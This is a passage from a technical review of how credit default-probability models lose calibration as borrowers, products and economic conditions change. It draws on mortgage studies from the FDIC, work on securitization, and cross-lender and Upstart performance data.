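A looser approval policy is risky even when it causes only covariate shift. A lender that has never approved borrowers with scores below 600 has no outcomes for them, so it must extrapolate their PDs. When underwriters stop verifying incomes, as they may if the lender plans to sell the loans, borrowers with the same recorded income become riskier on average, which is another example of the missing-variable problem.

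Hand listed changes in marketing and advertising among the most important reasons that the mix of applicants changes. A new sales channel may bring in people whose circumstances differ from those of earlier applicants, even if their application forms look similar. A new product can change the same person's risk, and Qian and colleagues note that a change in the interest rate may too.

Their example of covariate shift is less clear. They suggest that a model based on income may slowly fail as wages rise. If people simply earn more, a model that predicts the right default risk at every income stays calibrated. But if prices have risen as well, an income of $50,000 buys less than it did, and the default risk at that income may have changed, which would be concept shift.

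Changes in data definitions are easier to date. If an application form switches from income before tax to income after tax, every new applicant appears poorer and receives a PD that is too high. If the lender starts counting loans as defaulted at 60 days overdue instead of 90, the default rate rises even though nobody's repayments have changed. Gayler warned that lenders may change their systems and procedures at any time, so the data can change suddenly even when the applicants stay the same.

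### Why borrower features cannot identify the shift

Lenders see the features of new borrowers long before their outcomes. Suppose the lender that records income type finds that the salaried share of the band has fallen from 80% to 75%. If this is covariate shift, 4.5% of the band will default and the old PDs are still right.

If it is label shift, the extra irregular earners mean that the band contains more future defaulters. In the original data, 60% of defaulters and 18.3% of non-defaulters had irregular earnings. For irregular earners to make up 25% of the band, the default rate d must satisfy

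0.6d + 0.183(1 − d) = 0.25

which gives a default rate of 16%. The same features therefore imply a default rate of 4.5% or 16%, depending on an assumption that the features cannot test.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this. They showed that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be calculated from the old data and the new features only if some assumption about the shift determines P(Y | X). In their example, any method that gives the right error rate under covariate shift gives the wrong one under label shift, and vice versa. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the features do not change at all, so a method that relies on them finds no shift, however much the outcomes have changed.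 Both concept-shift rows in the table above are examples of this case.

Each type of shift needs a different correction. After covariate shift, a model that is right at every feature value needs no correction. Label shift is corrected by multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor, while correcting for concept shift generally requires new outcomes from the groups whose risk changed. If the lender in the table's covariate-shift row saw the default rate rise from 4% to 7% and applied the label-shift correction, its average PD would go from 7%, which was correct, to 11.7%. Even a lender that forecast the new default rate perfectly couldn't tell from that rate alone which correction to use, because all four changes in the table produce 7%.

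Once outcomes are known, the lender can compare default rates between the two periods for borrowers with the same features, but may still miss small changes. In the LendingClub audit, Shoeibi and colleagues added artificial concept shifts to the 2016 loans by altering outcomes according to borrowers' debt-to-income ratios and credit scores. They then checked whether a model retrained on the altered outcomes ranked borrowers better than the 2013 model did. This check clearly detected only the largest change, which altered 9.2% of outcomes, and only for the random forests. They had 293,057 loans from 2016, more than many lenders make in a year.

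### Whether flexible models lose calibration faster

Hand and Gayler expected flexible models to age faster than simple ones. Hand reasoned that simple models capture the broad patterns in the data, while flexible ones also fit smaller patterns that are less likely to last. Gayler reported that credit scorers tend to trust main effects (the effect of each feature on its own) more than interactions (where the effect of one feature depends on another). He suggested fitting a linear model first and then fitting a tree to its errors, so that most of the prediction would come from the more stable linear part.

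This argument covers two faults. A flexible model may fit chance patterns in its training sample, which makes its PDs too spread out from the first day. Or it may learn a pattern that was real in the training period but later disappeared, such as low default rates among customers recruited through one promotion. Only the second fault causes a loss of calibration over time. In the LendingClub audit, the random forests' PDs were too spread out from the start and were no more spread out three years later.

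Flexible models can cope better with covariate shift because they can capture relationships that simpler models miss. Suppose high card balances raise default risk sharply among new customers and hardly at all among established ones. A logistic regression with a single weight for card balances gives both groups an average effect. Its PDs are too low for new customers with high balances and too high for established ones, and these errors can cancel out until the lender takes on more new customers. A model that captures the interaction avoids this problem. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues describe Kanamori and Shimodaira's result that covariate shift heavily biases the standard method of fitting a model when the model is too simple for the true relationship. Giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones can remove the bias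 in large samples, but it makes the estimates noisier.

So a flexible model should do better when the mix of borrowers changes, and a simple one when the finer patterns of risk change. There is little direct evidence from lending. In the LendingClub audit, logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting had similar calibration errors on the 2016 loans. A single shift in the log-odds, set using the 2016 default rate, removed 64% to 93% of the error, so most of it came from a change in the overall level of default that affected simple and flexible models alike. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports that a richer model of borrowers' credit histories still outperformed logistic regression on later loans, by 0.0078 in AUC. But AUC measures ranking, so this result is little evidence about calibration.

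Medical studies have found mixed results on whether logistic regression stays calibrated over time. According to the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a study of hospital readmissions found that logistic regression had calibration slopes close to 1 in later periods, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. But in a study of deaths among dialysis patients, logistic regression had a slope as high as 1.567, which means its predictions were much too close together.

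To settle the question, researchers would have to fit a simple and a flexible model to the same features of the same loans, then recalibrate both on held-back loans from the training period so that they started equally well calibrated. They would then have to track both through many later vintages at several lenders. Rahman and Tabassum followed LendingClub loans year by year from 2010 to 2018, but used only XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting. Shoeibi and colleagues compared three kinds of model, but on a single later year.

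Such a test could distinguish between the two explanations. If omitted interactions are the main problem, the simple model's calibration error should grow as the mix of borrowers changes, and should largely disappear when researchers reweight the later loans to match the original mix. If flexible models depend on patterns that do not last, their calibration should worsen faster than the simple model's, and reweighting should not restore it.

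## Mortgage models tested on other years

US mortgage records span enough good and bad years to show how inaccurate a model's PDs can become when the economy changes. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) fitted models to the loans of each year from 2004 to 2016 and tested every model on the loans of all thirteen years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, published the study as a working paper.

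The records come from companies that collect mortgage payments and cover between 37% and 70% of the US market. A loan counts as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower falls 90 days behind or goes bankrupt, or the lender writes the loan off or starts foreclosure. The features include the borrower's credit score, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Kiefer and Mayock modelled purchase loans and refinancing separately. The figures below are for purchase loans unless otherwise stated.

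Thirteen training years and thirteen test years make 169 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated

error = (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

For a logistic regression, the predicted number of defaults is the sum of the PDs. An error of +100% means the model predicted twice as many defaults as occurred, and −50% means it predicted half as many. The error is the O:E ratio in another form, so it measures only the overall level of the PDs. When the training and test years are the same, a logistic regression's error is zero by construction.

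### Errors between single years

The default rate rose from 3.5% for loans made in 2004 to 11.8% for those made in 2007, then fell to 1.4% for 2015. The logistic regression trained on 2007 loans overpredicted defaults in every other year, by 12% for 2008 and by 363% for 2015, or 4.6 times as many as occurred. The model trained on 2015 loans underpredicted 2007 defaults by more than 84%, so more than six times as many borrowers defaulted as it predicted. The second error is larger as a ratio, but its percentage is smaller because an underprediction can't exceed 100%.

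The age of the training data mattered less than how much the economy had changed. When the economy was changing quickly, a gap of one year was enough to cause large errors. The 2006 model underpredicted 2007 defaults by 37%, and by more than 52% for refinancing. The 2007 model overpredicted 2006 defaults by 47%, and by 113% for refinancing. The 2012 model's errors stayed between −20% and +5% on loans from the next four years, when default rates barely moved.

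According to the published figures, changes in the mix of borrowers explain only part of the fall in default rates. The 2007 model predicted an average default rate of about 6.6% for the 2015 loans, compared with 11.8% in its own training data. Better credit scores and other recorded features account for that difference. The remaining drop, from 6.6% to the actual 1.4%, is concept shift. The mix explains even less of the fall when estimated with the 2015 model, which predicted an average default rate below 1.9% for the 2007 borrowers.

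Half of the cross-year pairs train a model on later loans and test it on earlier ones, which a lender could not do in practice. Even the one-year forward tests are optimistic, because at the start of 2007 a lender's newest complete vintage would have been 2004.

### Perfect foresight of the economy

Kiefer and Mayock also fitted a "perfect foresight" version of the logistic regression, which includes the changes in county house prices, county unemployment and the national 30-year mortgage rate over the 24 months after a loan is made. No lender knows these changes when it makes the loan.

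Foresight cut the 2006 model's underprediction of 2007 defaults from 37% to 12%, and its underprediction of refinancing from 52% to 32%. The largest overprediction of 2015 defaults by any single-year model fell from 363% to 136%. But errors remained large when a model from one year was used to predict a year with a very different economy. With foresight, the 2005 model overpredicted 2015 defaults by 109%, and the 2015 model underpredicted 2005 defaults by 74%.

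For 2007 loans, the largest underprediction grew from 85% to 90%. A likely reason is that a model trained on a year of rising house prices has to extrapolate the effect of a fall. Knowing that prices will drop by 12% helps little if the training data contain few examples of how borrowers respond to such a drop.

### Problems with the random-forest result

Kiefer and Mayock concluded that a random forest with perfect foresight usually predicted defaults less accurately than the corresponding logistic regression. However, they counted a loan as a predicted default if at least 70% of the forest's 2,000 trees voted for default, instead of adding up the forest's probabilities, so this is not a clean test of calibration. Suppose 1,000 loans each have a true PD of 5%. A calibrated model's PDs add up to 50 defaults, but if every loan receives the same share of votes, the forest predicts either zero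 defaults or 1,000.

The researchers also rebalanced the training data. For each year, they added synthetic defaults until defaults made up 20% of the loans, then trained each tree on 50,000 defaults and 50,000 non-defaults. The 2015 data had 9,619 real defaults among about 679,000 loans, so roughly 94% of the defaults in the rebalanced data were synthetic. Half the loans in every tree's sample were defaults, whether the true rate that year was 12% or 1%. The samples therefore lost information about the true default rate, which calibration depends on. The 70% threshold could not restore this information, since the researchers chose that threshold using 2004 loans and kept it for every year.

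The forest trained on 2007 loans predicted only 543 defaults among the 2015 loans, 94% too few. The ordinary logistic regression had overpredicted the same defaults by 363%. Rebalancing had removed the high default rate of 2007 from the training data, and the 2015 borrowers probably looked safe compared with those of 2007 because they had better credit scores and house prices were rising. Kiefer and Mayock report that forests trained on the original data did even worse, but they judged those forests by the same error measure.

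One comparison in the paper also appears to mix up the two models. Kiefer and Mayock write that the foresight logistic regression trained on 2015 loans underpredicted 2016 defaults by 53%, and they use this to argue that the forest deteriorates faster over a single year. But in their results table, single-year foresight regressions underpredicted 2016 defaults by at most 37%, and ordinary ones by at most 28%. A 53% underprediction is within the forest's range, so the figure probably belongs to the forest.

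A fairer test would correct the forest's vote shares for the rebalancing and then add them up as probabilities. The LendingClub audit, which did compare probabilities, found similar calibration errors for the two kinds of model.

### Securitization and unrecorded information

Before the FDIC paper, research on these failures focused on the subprime market, which served borrowers with poor credit records. Kiefer and Mayock cite a 2012 study by An and colleagues, whose model of subprime loans from 2003 underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by roughly 40%. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig attributed such errors to securitization, the sale of loans to investors as securities.

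Their argument is that securitization weakens a lender's incentive to collect soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant may soon lose their job. Unlike hard information, such as a credit score, soft information is difficult to document and pass on to an investor. A lender that will keep the loan has reason to pay for soft information because the lender bears the loss if the borrower defaults, but one that will sell the loan has little reason to, since investors can't verify the information and won't pay for it. As securitization spreads, lenders approve more of the bad risks that loan officers would once have turned away, and borrowers with the same recorded features become riskier on average.

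To test this, they fitted a logistic regression to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of such loans. They then applied it to loans from 2001 to 2006, when the share averaged about 70%. The model underpredicted defaults in every year. Among 2004 loans, 13.9% defaulted within 24 months, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. For 2006 loans the gap was 25.5 points, even though the data ended before some of those loans had completed their 24 months.

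Several other results fit the explanation:

- The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high LTVs, for whom soft information should matter most.
- From 2003 on, they were also larger for loans with little documentation of income and assets.
- Models of low-documentation loans from the late 1990s had an average error close to zero on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off.
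- Credit scores and LTVs explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had come to rely on little else.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version, adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

Falling house prices could also explain some of the errors, but not those on loans from 2001 to 2004, because national prices were still higher 24 months after those loans began. They matter a great deal for 2006 loans. Refitting the model on all loans from 1997 to 2005 reduced the gap to 15.1 points, and adding the later change in state house prices reduced it to 6.1. Rajan and colleagues treat the remainder as support for their explanation. But the refitted model was fitted mostly to years of rising prices, so it may have understated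 the effect of a fall, as the foresight models in the FDIC study probably did.

The data also don't include each lender's securitization rate. The researchers relied on the market-wide trend, and other things were changing in the same years.

The foresight model trained on 2009 loans overpredicted 2015 defaults by 42%, and by 52% for refinancing. The rise and fall of private securitization can't explain this error, because investors had largely stopped buying privately issued mortgage securities by 2009. Those securities took 42% of new first mortgages in 2006 and only 2% in the first nine months of 2019. Private securitization may still have contributed to the larger errors before 2008. Other factors, such as the requirements of the government-backed buyers that still took most new mortgages, may also have changed how lenders screened borrowers after 2009.

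### House prices and home equity

Kiefer and Mayock proposed an explanation that does not depend on securitization. Borrowers tend to default after an event such as losing their income or owing more than the home is worth (negative equity). A lender can't observe these events in advance, so its model uses features such as LTV as substitutes. Even a borrower with a 95% LTV soon gains equity if house prices rise, but ends up in negative equity if they fall by 12%. The relationship between LTV and default can therefore change even if borrowers always respond to negative equity in the same way.

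They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same US households over time, to measure how well a household's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) in each survey from 1999 to 2015 predicted negative equity two years later. Between 1999 and 2003, households with an LTV 10 percentage points higher were about 1 percentage point more likely to have negative equity. The difference was 3.8 points in 2007 and 5.3 in 2009, and had fallen to 1.5 by 2015. The relationship between households' mortgage payments and their income was stable across the surveys.

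About a quarter of the surveyed households with a mortgage from 2007 were in negative equity by 2009, compared with 9% of all mortgage holders. The sample had only 108 such households, so the exact share is uncertain.

The mortgage models also relied on LTV to very different degrees. In the 2007 foresight model, borrowers with LTVs above 99% were 17.6 percentage points more likely to default than otherwise similar borrowers with LTVs of 60% or less. In the 2016 model, the difference was 0.9 points. The difference between the top and bottom credit-score groups shrank from 36 points to 4.8.

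This is partly because differences measured in percentage points shrink with the default rate, even if relative risks stay the same, and the 2016 default rate was less than a sixth of the 2007 rate. The lower default rate roughly explains why the credit-score effect fell by a factor of 7.5, but not why the LTV effect fell by a factor of almost 20, so the link between LTV and default seems to have weakened for purchase loans. The evidence from refinancing is less clear, because the default rate there fell by a factor of 17 and the LTV effect by about 24.

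This explanation fits the post-2008 errors better than securitization does. House prices fell by an average of 6% in the two years after borrowers took out the 2009 loans, but rose by 11% in the two years after the 2015 loans. A model trained on 2009 loans should therefore overpredict defaults on 2015 loans, and it did. Prices rose for borrowers from 2012 and each of the next four years, and the 2012 model made much smaller errors.

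But house prices probably don't explain all of the error. The foresight model included the county price changes and still overpredicted 2015 defaults by 42%. Some of that error may arise because the model adds the price change as a separate variable, although a fall in prices matters most to borrowers with high LTVs. The survey analysis covers negative equity but not defaults, so it can't show how much of the error house prices explain.

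Kiefer and Mayock suggest that borrowers' expectations also matter. People who expect house prices to rise may choose a different loan-to-value ratio (LTV) from those who expect a fall, and their expectations are more accurate in some years than in others. This is a form of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships in past data can stop holding when people change their behaviour in response to new conditions.

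### Who borrows at different points in the credit cycle

The people who apply for mortgages may also change in ways that lenders don't record. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá (2016), in *Consumer Risk Appetite, the Credit Cycle, and the Housing Bubble*, call this macroeconomic adverse selection. They suggest that cautious people enter the market when mortgage rates have fallen and stay out when rates have risen, leaving applicants who are riskier than their credit scores and loan-to-value ratios indicate.

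One study examined fixed-rate mortgages made from 2000 to 2009, followed them until 2014, and counted borrowers who were 60 to 89 days behind. It used an age-period-cohort model to separate the effects of a loan's age, the calendar date and the loan's vintage, then added the borrower's recorded features. These features explained only about half of the variation in risk between vintages. The unexplained risk was lowest for loans from early 2003 and highest for loans from 2007, and the pattern was similar among borrowers with low, medium and high credit scores.

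Breeden and Canals-Cerdá compared this unexplained risk with a Federal Reserve survey of senior loan officers. The risk had a correlation of −0.69 (±0.30) with reported demand for mortgages, so loans made when demand was strong tended to be safer. Its correlation with reported tightening of lending standards was +0.41 (±0.38), although tighter standards should reduce risk. Demand was stronger after mortgage rates had fallen for two years.

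These correlations come from a single credit cycle, in which interest rates, house prices and lending practices changed together. The survey also measures demand only at the national level. The results can't distinguish a change in who applied from the mechanism that Rajan and colleagues propose, a change in whom lenders accepted on grounds missing from the data.

Breeden and Canals-Cerdá's study ends with 2009 loans, but its reasoning can be applied to later ones. Mortgage rates in the FDIC study fell by about 21% between 2007 and 2009 (from 6% to about 4.7%, for example) and by only about 2% between 2013 and 2015. Based on interest rates alone, the 2009 borrowers should have been more cautious, and a model trained on them should have underpredicted 2015 defaults, but it overpredicted them. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá also found that demand was stronger when house prices were rising, which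 would favour the 2015 borrowers, but they estimated that effect from only one rise and fall in prices. Changes in who borrows may have contributed to the later errors, but interest rates don't explain the direction of those errors.

### Training on a mix of years

Training on many years might help if single-year models fail because they reflect one set of economic conditions. Kiefer and Mayock trained each type of model on every year except the one they tested it on. The table gives the errors for purchase loans in selected years. The ranges for single-year training include the model trained on the test year itself.

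| Test year | Default rate | Ordinary logistic, single year | Ordinary logistic, mixed years | Foresight logistic, single year | Foresight logistic, mixed years | Random forest, mixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.5% | −71% to +276% | +94% | −74% to +10% | −14% | +114% |
| 2006 | 8.6% | −83% to +47% | −29% | −80% to 0% | −16% | +157% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −85% to 0% | −55% | −90% to 0% | −4% | +216% |
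| 2009 | 3.8% | −46% to +119% | +17% | −26% to +117% | +32% | +189% |
| 2012 | 2.1% | −40% to +225% | +68% | −39% to +98% | −1% | +4% |
| 2014 | 1.6% | −2% to +352% | +112% | −6% to +166% | +28% | −51% |
| 2015 | 1.4% | 0% to +363% | +111% | −3% to +136% | +32% | −27% |
| 2016 | 1.8% | −28% to +263% | +62% | −37% to +86% | +5% | −86% |

Training the ordinary logistic regression on a mix of years avoided the worst errors but left large ones. The model learned roughly an average default risk, so it predicted too few defaults in the crisis and about twice as many as occurred in 2014 and 2015. In a calm period, a lender would have done better with a model trained on 2012 alone.

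Mixed training helped the foresight regression much more. Its errors across all thirteen years ranged from −16% to +32%. For 2007 loans, the mixed model's error was −4%, compared with an average of −51% for single-year foresight models. Neither perfect forecasts nor varied data alone reduced errors this much. The mixed data included both rising and falling house prices, so the model could learn how falling prices affect defaults.

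A lender could not have matched these results at the time. The model that predicted 2007 defaults was trained on loans from 2008 and later years, and it was given data on how the economy actually developed. A lender with only pre-crisis loans would have had few examples of falling house prices, and its economic forecasts would have contained errors.

In the refinancing results, the mixed foresight model overpredicted defaults by 303% for 2014 and 563% for 2015, a larger error than any single-year foresight model made. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's refinancing table gives identical mixed-year errors for the ordinary and foresight regressions in both 2006 and 2007, which suggests a copying mistake.

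The random forest's errors ranged from −86% to +216%, and for 2007 to 2010 it often overpredicted by more than any single-year forest. Kiefer and Mayock again trained the trees on equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults and counted the trees' votes, so these results provide little evidence about whether mixed data would improve a forest's default probabilities.

Rajan and colleagues warned that using a longer history can make predictions worse because it combines periods in which lenders behaved differently, but Breeden and Canals-Cerdá recommended fitting models over a full credit cycle whenever possible. The FDIC results support using a full cycle for purchase loans if the model also includes the state of the economy. Without that information, pooling the years mostly reduces extreme errors to moderate ones.

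### Loans from 2018 to 2021

Default rates on newer mortgages have also changed abruptly. *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis* (Lee and Lee, 2025) uses 30-year fixed-rate loans from Freddie Mac. It defines default as falling at least 60 days behind within 36 months, which is broader than the FDIC study's definition.

| Year of loan | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
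| 2018 | 357,132 | 18,271 | 5.1% |
| 2019 | 403,324 | 22,961 | 5.7% |
| 2020 | 501,132 | 13,673 | 2.7% |
| 2021 | 613,717 | 15,987 | 2.6% |

These outcomes show how large an error could be, although they don't come from testing a model on later loans. If the borrowers of 2019 and 2020 had the same features, a model fitted to the 2019 loans would have overpredicted defaults on the 2020 loans by 109%. Unemployment surged in spring 2020, during the first 36 months of the 2018 and 2019 loans, whereas many 2020 borrowers took out their mortgages after unemployment had peaked.

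Lee and Lee's own model includes economic variables, and one of them, house prices, shows the risk of learning from a single period. In their results, higher house prices go with more defaults, the reverse of what the home-equity explanation implies. National prices rose through most of the period, so the model had little data on what happens when they fall. If prices dropped, this part of the model would predict fewer defaults just as more borrowers came to owe more than their homes were worth.

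Loans from 2022 and 2023 would test macroeconomic adverse selection more sharply, because mortgage rates more than doubled during 2022. If Breeden and Canals-Cerdá are right, those borrowers should default more often than earlier borrowers with the same recorded features, even after allowing for later changes in house prices and unemployment.

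## How much the loss differs between lenders and datasets

The mortgage records combine loans from many lenders, so they show how errors vary between years but not between lenders. The broadest comparison of lenders uses the 18 consumer-loan datasets that Fonseca and Lopes, of the company James Finance, assembled in 2017. Some came from unnamed banks and other lenders, and the rest from the public files of online lending platforms.

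### Eighteen datasets and 162 runs

Most of the datasets held tens of thousands of loans, and a few held hundreds of thousands. Default rates were mostly below 20%, with a median of about 6%. Some datasets covered only a few weeks and others a few years.

Fonseca and Lopes fitted a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model on each dataset, using their split by date (60% for training, 20% for recalibration and the latest 20% for testing). Recalibration adjusts a model's PDs without refitting the model. They tested each model without recalibration, with sigmoid (Platt) scaling, which passes the predictions through a fitted S-shaped curve, and with isotonic regression, which fits a stepped curve that never falls. With three models, three treatments and 18 datasets, there were 162 runs.

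All three types of model had worse Brier scores on the latest loans than on their training loans. Without recalibration, the random forests and gradient boosting beat logistic regression on the latest loans in most datasets, but in some they did considerably worse. The effects of recalibration also varied:

| | Sigmoid scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Almost no improvement on average | Better in more than 75% of datasets, sometimes by a lot |
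| Random forest | Largest gains of the three models, but worse in about 25% of datasets | Slightly better than with sigmoid scaling |
| Gradient boosting | Better in most datasets, slightly worse in just over 25% | Better on average |

After isotonic regression, both tree-based models clearly outperformed logistic regression. These percentages are rough because there were only 18 datasets. "More than 75%" means at least 14 of them, and 14 out of 18 is compatible with a true share of about 52% to 94% of lenders.

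The recalibration results are the most informative part of the study because nearly all of the change in a model's Brier score after recalibration must come from calibration. The original and recalibrated versions are tested on the same loans, so the outcome variance is identical. Sigmoid scaling also leaves the ranking of borrowers unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties.

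But the gains don't measure how much calibration the models had lost over time, because a model can start out miscalibrated. The random forests in the 2026 LendingClub audit did, and the same fault could explain why the 2017 forests gained most from sigmoid scaling.

The results for the logistic regressions are harder to interpret. Isotonic regression improved their calibration, but sigmoid scaling did almost nothing, even though it can correct PDs that are too low or too high overall. Their errors may have varied across levels of risk in a way that a sigmoid could not fix, whereas most of the error in the LendingClub audit came from a change in the overall level. Another possible explanation is that the sigmoid was fitted to PDs instead of log-odds, which distorts predictions that were already correct. Fonseca and Lopes write that it can take either PDs or scores as input.

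### Separating age from overfitting

The fall in performance from training to test loans is weaker evidence of ageing. A flexible model partly memorises its training loans, so it scores worse on any new loans, including loans made in the same month. The Brier score also rises with the default rate.

In an invented example, a random forest is calibrated on new loans from its training period, when 6% of borrowers default. The default rate later rises by 2 percentage points at every level of risk, to 8% overall.

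| Test loans | Brier score | Increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training loans themselves | 0.0100 | | |
| Held-back loans from the same period | 0.0540 | 0.0440 | Overfitting |
| Later loans | 0.0716 | 0.0176 | Outcome variance (0.0172) and calibration error (0.0004) |

Calibration error accounts for less than 1% of the total increase of 0.0616, even though a third more borrowers now default than the model predicts. Without the middle row, which gives the result for held-back loans from the training period, a reader might attribute the whole increase to the passage of time. Fonseca and Lopes did not test their models on such loans.

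A researcher would add this control by holding out a random fifth of the training-period loans from fitting. The difference between the training loans and the held-out sample measures overfitting, and the difference between the held-out sample and the later loans measures what changed over time. The O:E ratio and the calibration intercept, with the slope held at 1, would show changes in level that the Brier score obscures. The held-out sample and the later loans should contain the same number of defaults, so that chance affects them equally.

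The later loans may also be harder for any model to predict. A researcher could check this by training a new model on some of them and testing both it and the old model on the rest. To measure separately how much newer outcomes help recalibration, the researcher could recalibrate one copy of the old model on held-back loans from the training period and another on more recent loans, then compare the two. The LendingClub audit used both held-back loans and new models, but it covers only one platform.

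Even with these controls, the published results of the 2017 study do not show why the datasets differed. Fonseca and Lopes pooled the scores into box plots to keep the lenders anonymous, so readers cannot match a dataset's result to its default rate, length or type of lender.

### Six US credit-card issuers

*Risk and Risk Management in the Credit Card Industry* (Butaru, Chen and colleagues, 2015), an older study of a different question, gives results for individual lenders. It used account records that a US regulator had collected from six large banks for 2009 to 2013 to predict which accounts would fall at least 90 days behind within two, three or four quarters. The 87 predictor variables covered the account, the customer's other debts and the local economy.

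Their main measure was the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that become delinquent) and recall (the share of delinquent accounts that the model flags):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives each bank's average over six test dates for the two-quarter predictions, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Bank | Decision tree | Random forest | Logistic regression |
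|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1% (63.8–66.9) | 66.4% (63.6–68.3) | 51.7% (27.5–62.5) |
| 2 | 67.0% (64.2–68.1) | 67.0% (66.2–68.4) | 48.3% (6.0–67.7) |
| 3 | 81.6% (79.2–84.1) | 81.5% (79.4–83.7) | 76.8% (75.3–78.4) |
| 4 | 63.8% (62.1–65.3) | 63.5% (61.7–65.1) | 60.2% (58.4–62.0) |
| 5 | 69.6% (67.4–71.2) | 70.0% (68.9–71.3) | 67.3% (64.2–68.4) |
| 6 | 64.1% (52.6–71.0) | 68.9% (66.4–71.1) | 67.9% (65.5–70.5) |

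The decision trees' averages ranged from 63.8% at Bank 4 to 81.6% at Bank 3. Butaru and colleagues describe performance within each bank as relatively stable over time, which is true of the random forests but not of Bank 6's decision trees or the logistic regressions at Banks 1 and 2.

None of these figures measures calibration. For each test, the researchers flagged accounts using the cut-off that gave the highest F-measure on the test data. If every PD had been half its true value, the best cut-off would have halved too and the F-measure would have stayed the same. They wrote that they cared more about ranking accounts than about forecasting the delinquency rate. They also fitted new models every six months, so the stable results don't show how one model's performance changes over time.

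The F-measure also depends on the delinquency rate. A model that catches 70% of the accounts that become delinquent and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others has an F-measure of 64% if 1% of accounts become delinquent, and 77% if 4% do. Annual delinquency rates at the six banks ranged from 1.36% to 4.36%, which could account for large differences in F-measure. The delinquency rate doesn't explain Bank 3's lead, however, because the published error rates imply that well under 1% of its accounts became delinquent within two quarters, compared with about 1.5% at Bank 2.

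The banks' ranking also depended on the outcome window. With random forests, Bank 5 had the second-highest F-measure over two quarters but the lowest over three (37.6%) and four (14.3%). Bank 3 reached 51.8% over four quarters. A comparison of lenders based on one window may therefore not hold for another.

The banks differed in what predicted delinquency, too. Butaru and colleagues ranked the variables by importance in the decision trees. The rankings for different outcome windows correlated at about 0.90 to 0.94, while those for different banks correlated at only 0.47 to 0.80. Economic variables were among the 20 most important only at Banks 2 and 6. If the economy affects some banks' customers more than others', the same recession could cause different calibration errors at each bank.

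### Predicted and actual results at online lenders

Later comparisons across lenders are scarce, partly because of the available data. Qian and colleagues noted in 2021 that the main public credit-scoring datasets of the past did not give dates. Benchmarks have also concentrated on ranking. A newer example is the Home Credit competition, for which a consumer lender released dated applications with a default rate of about 3.14%. According to Medina and Kong's *Home Credit*, the competition scored models on their weekly Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1) and how it changed over time. Halving every PD would not have changed a model's score, because the ranking of applicants would have stayed the same.

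Lenders' disclosures come closer to a test of calibration. Defaults on loans made through Upstart, a US online platform that uses machine learning to price loans, fell by about half during 2020 and early 2021, when the government was sending households stimulus payments. Defaults then returned to their earlier level or rose above it, according to Upstart's *Q2 '22 Earnings Call* (2022). A model fully recalibrated to the halved rate would have predicted only half the defaults once the old rate returned. Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, said its models had largely captured the changes, so the actual error was probably smaller.

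The damage was visible in investors' returns. Institutional buyers, who mostly bought the riskier loans, targeted returns of about 8% a year. Twelve consecutive quarterly vintages beat their targets, but Upstart expected most of the 2021 vintages to miss theirs. In March 2022 an analyst quoted by S&P Global (2022) had already warned that securities backed by the 2021 loans were deteriorating faster than those from the three previous years. Upstart still expected an investor who had put equal amounts into every vintage since 2018 to earn 9.8%, because the good years outweighed the bad ones.

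Girouard (2022) reported in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* that, over the same period, all vintages of the safer loans that banks kept were on course to meet or beat their targets. This does not prove that PDs were more accurate for safer borrowers. If default rates were 40% higher than the PDs at every level of risk, a predicted 3% would become an actual 4.2%, while a predicted 15% would become 21%. The proportional error is the same, but the same number of riskier loans would have five times as many unexpected defaults.

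Girouard argued that the model had never been more accurate, citing its ability to separate low-risk from high-risk borrowers. The model could have had this ability, known as discrimination, even if its predicted probabilities of default were too low for all borrowers. Upstart's figures compare returns with targets, and returns also depend on interest rates, early repayment and recoveries after default.

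Upstart later changed how it reports loan performance. *Q1 2025 earnings* (2025) compares returns with the yield on US government bonds and starts with loans from 2023, which leaves out the vintages that disappointed investors. In its letter on 2025, Upstart reported that the eight vintages before the fourth quarter had beaten those yields by an average of 7.09 percentage points. A lender can achieve such returns even when defaults exceed its predictions, if it charges enough interest.

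The Upstart Macro Index is a more useful disclosure. It estimates how much the economy has raised or lowered defaults relative to a long-run average of 1.0. Upstart (2026) put it at 1.53 on 3 November 2026, meaning 53% more defaults than in normal conditions. In July, Upstart (2026) reported that the index had been above 1.0 since February 2022 and had peaked at 1.68 in January 2024.

Upstart regularly recalibrates its model to the latest reading, so a high index does not mean that its current predicted probabilities of default are too low. Errors arise when the index changes after Upstart has priced a loan. Upstart's activity log (2026) lists a reading of 1.39 for January 2026. If conditions stayed at November's level for the rest of a January loan's life, about 10% more borrowers would default than a model calibrated to 1.39 had predicted. The comparison is approximate because in July Upstart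 changed how it dates the readings.

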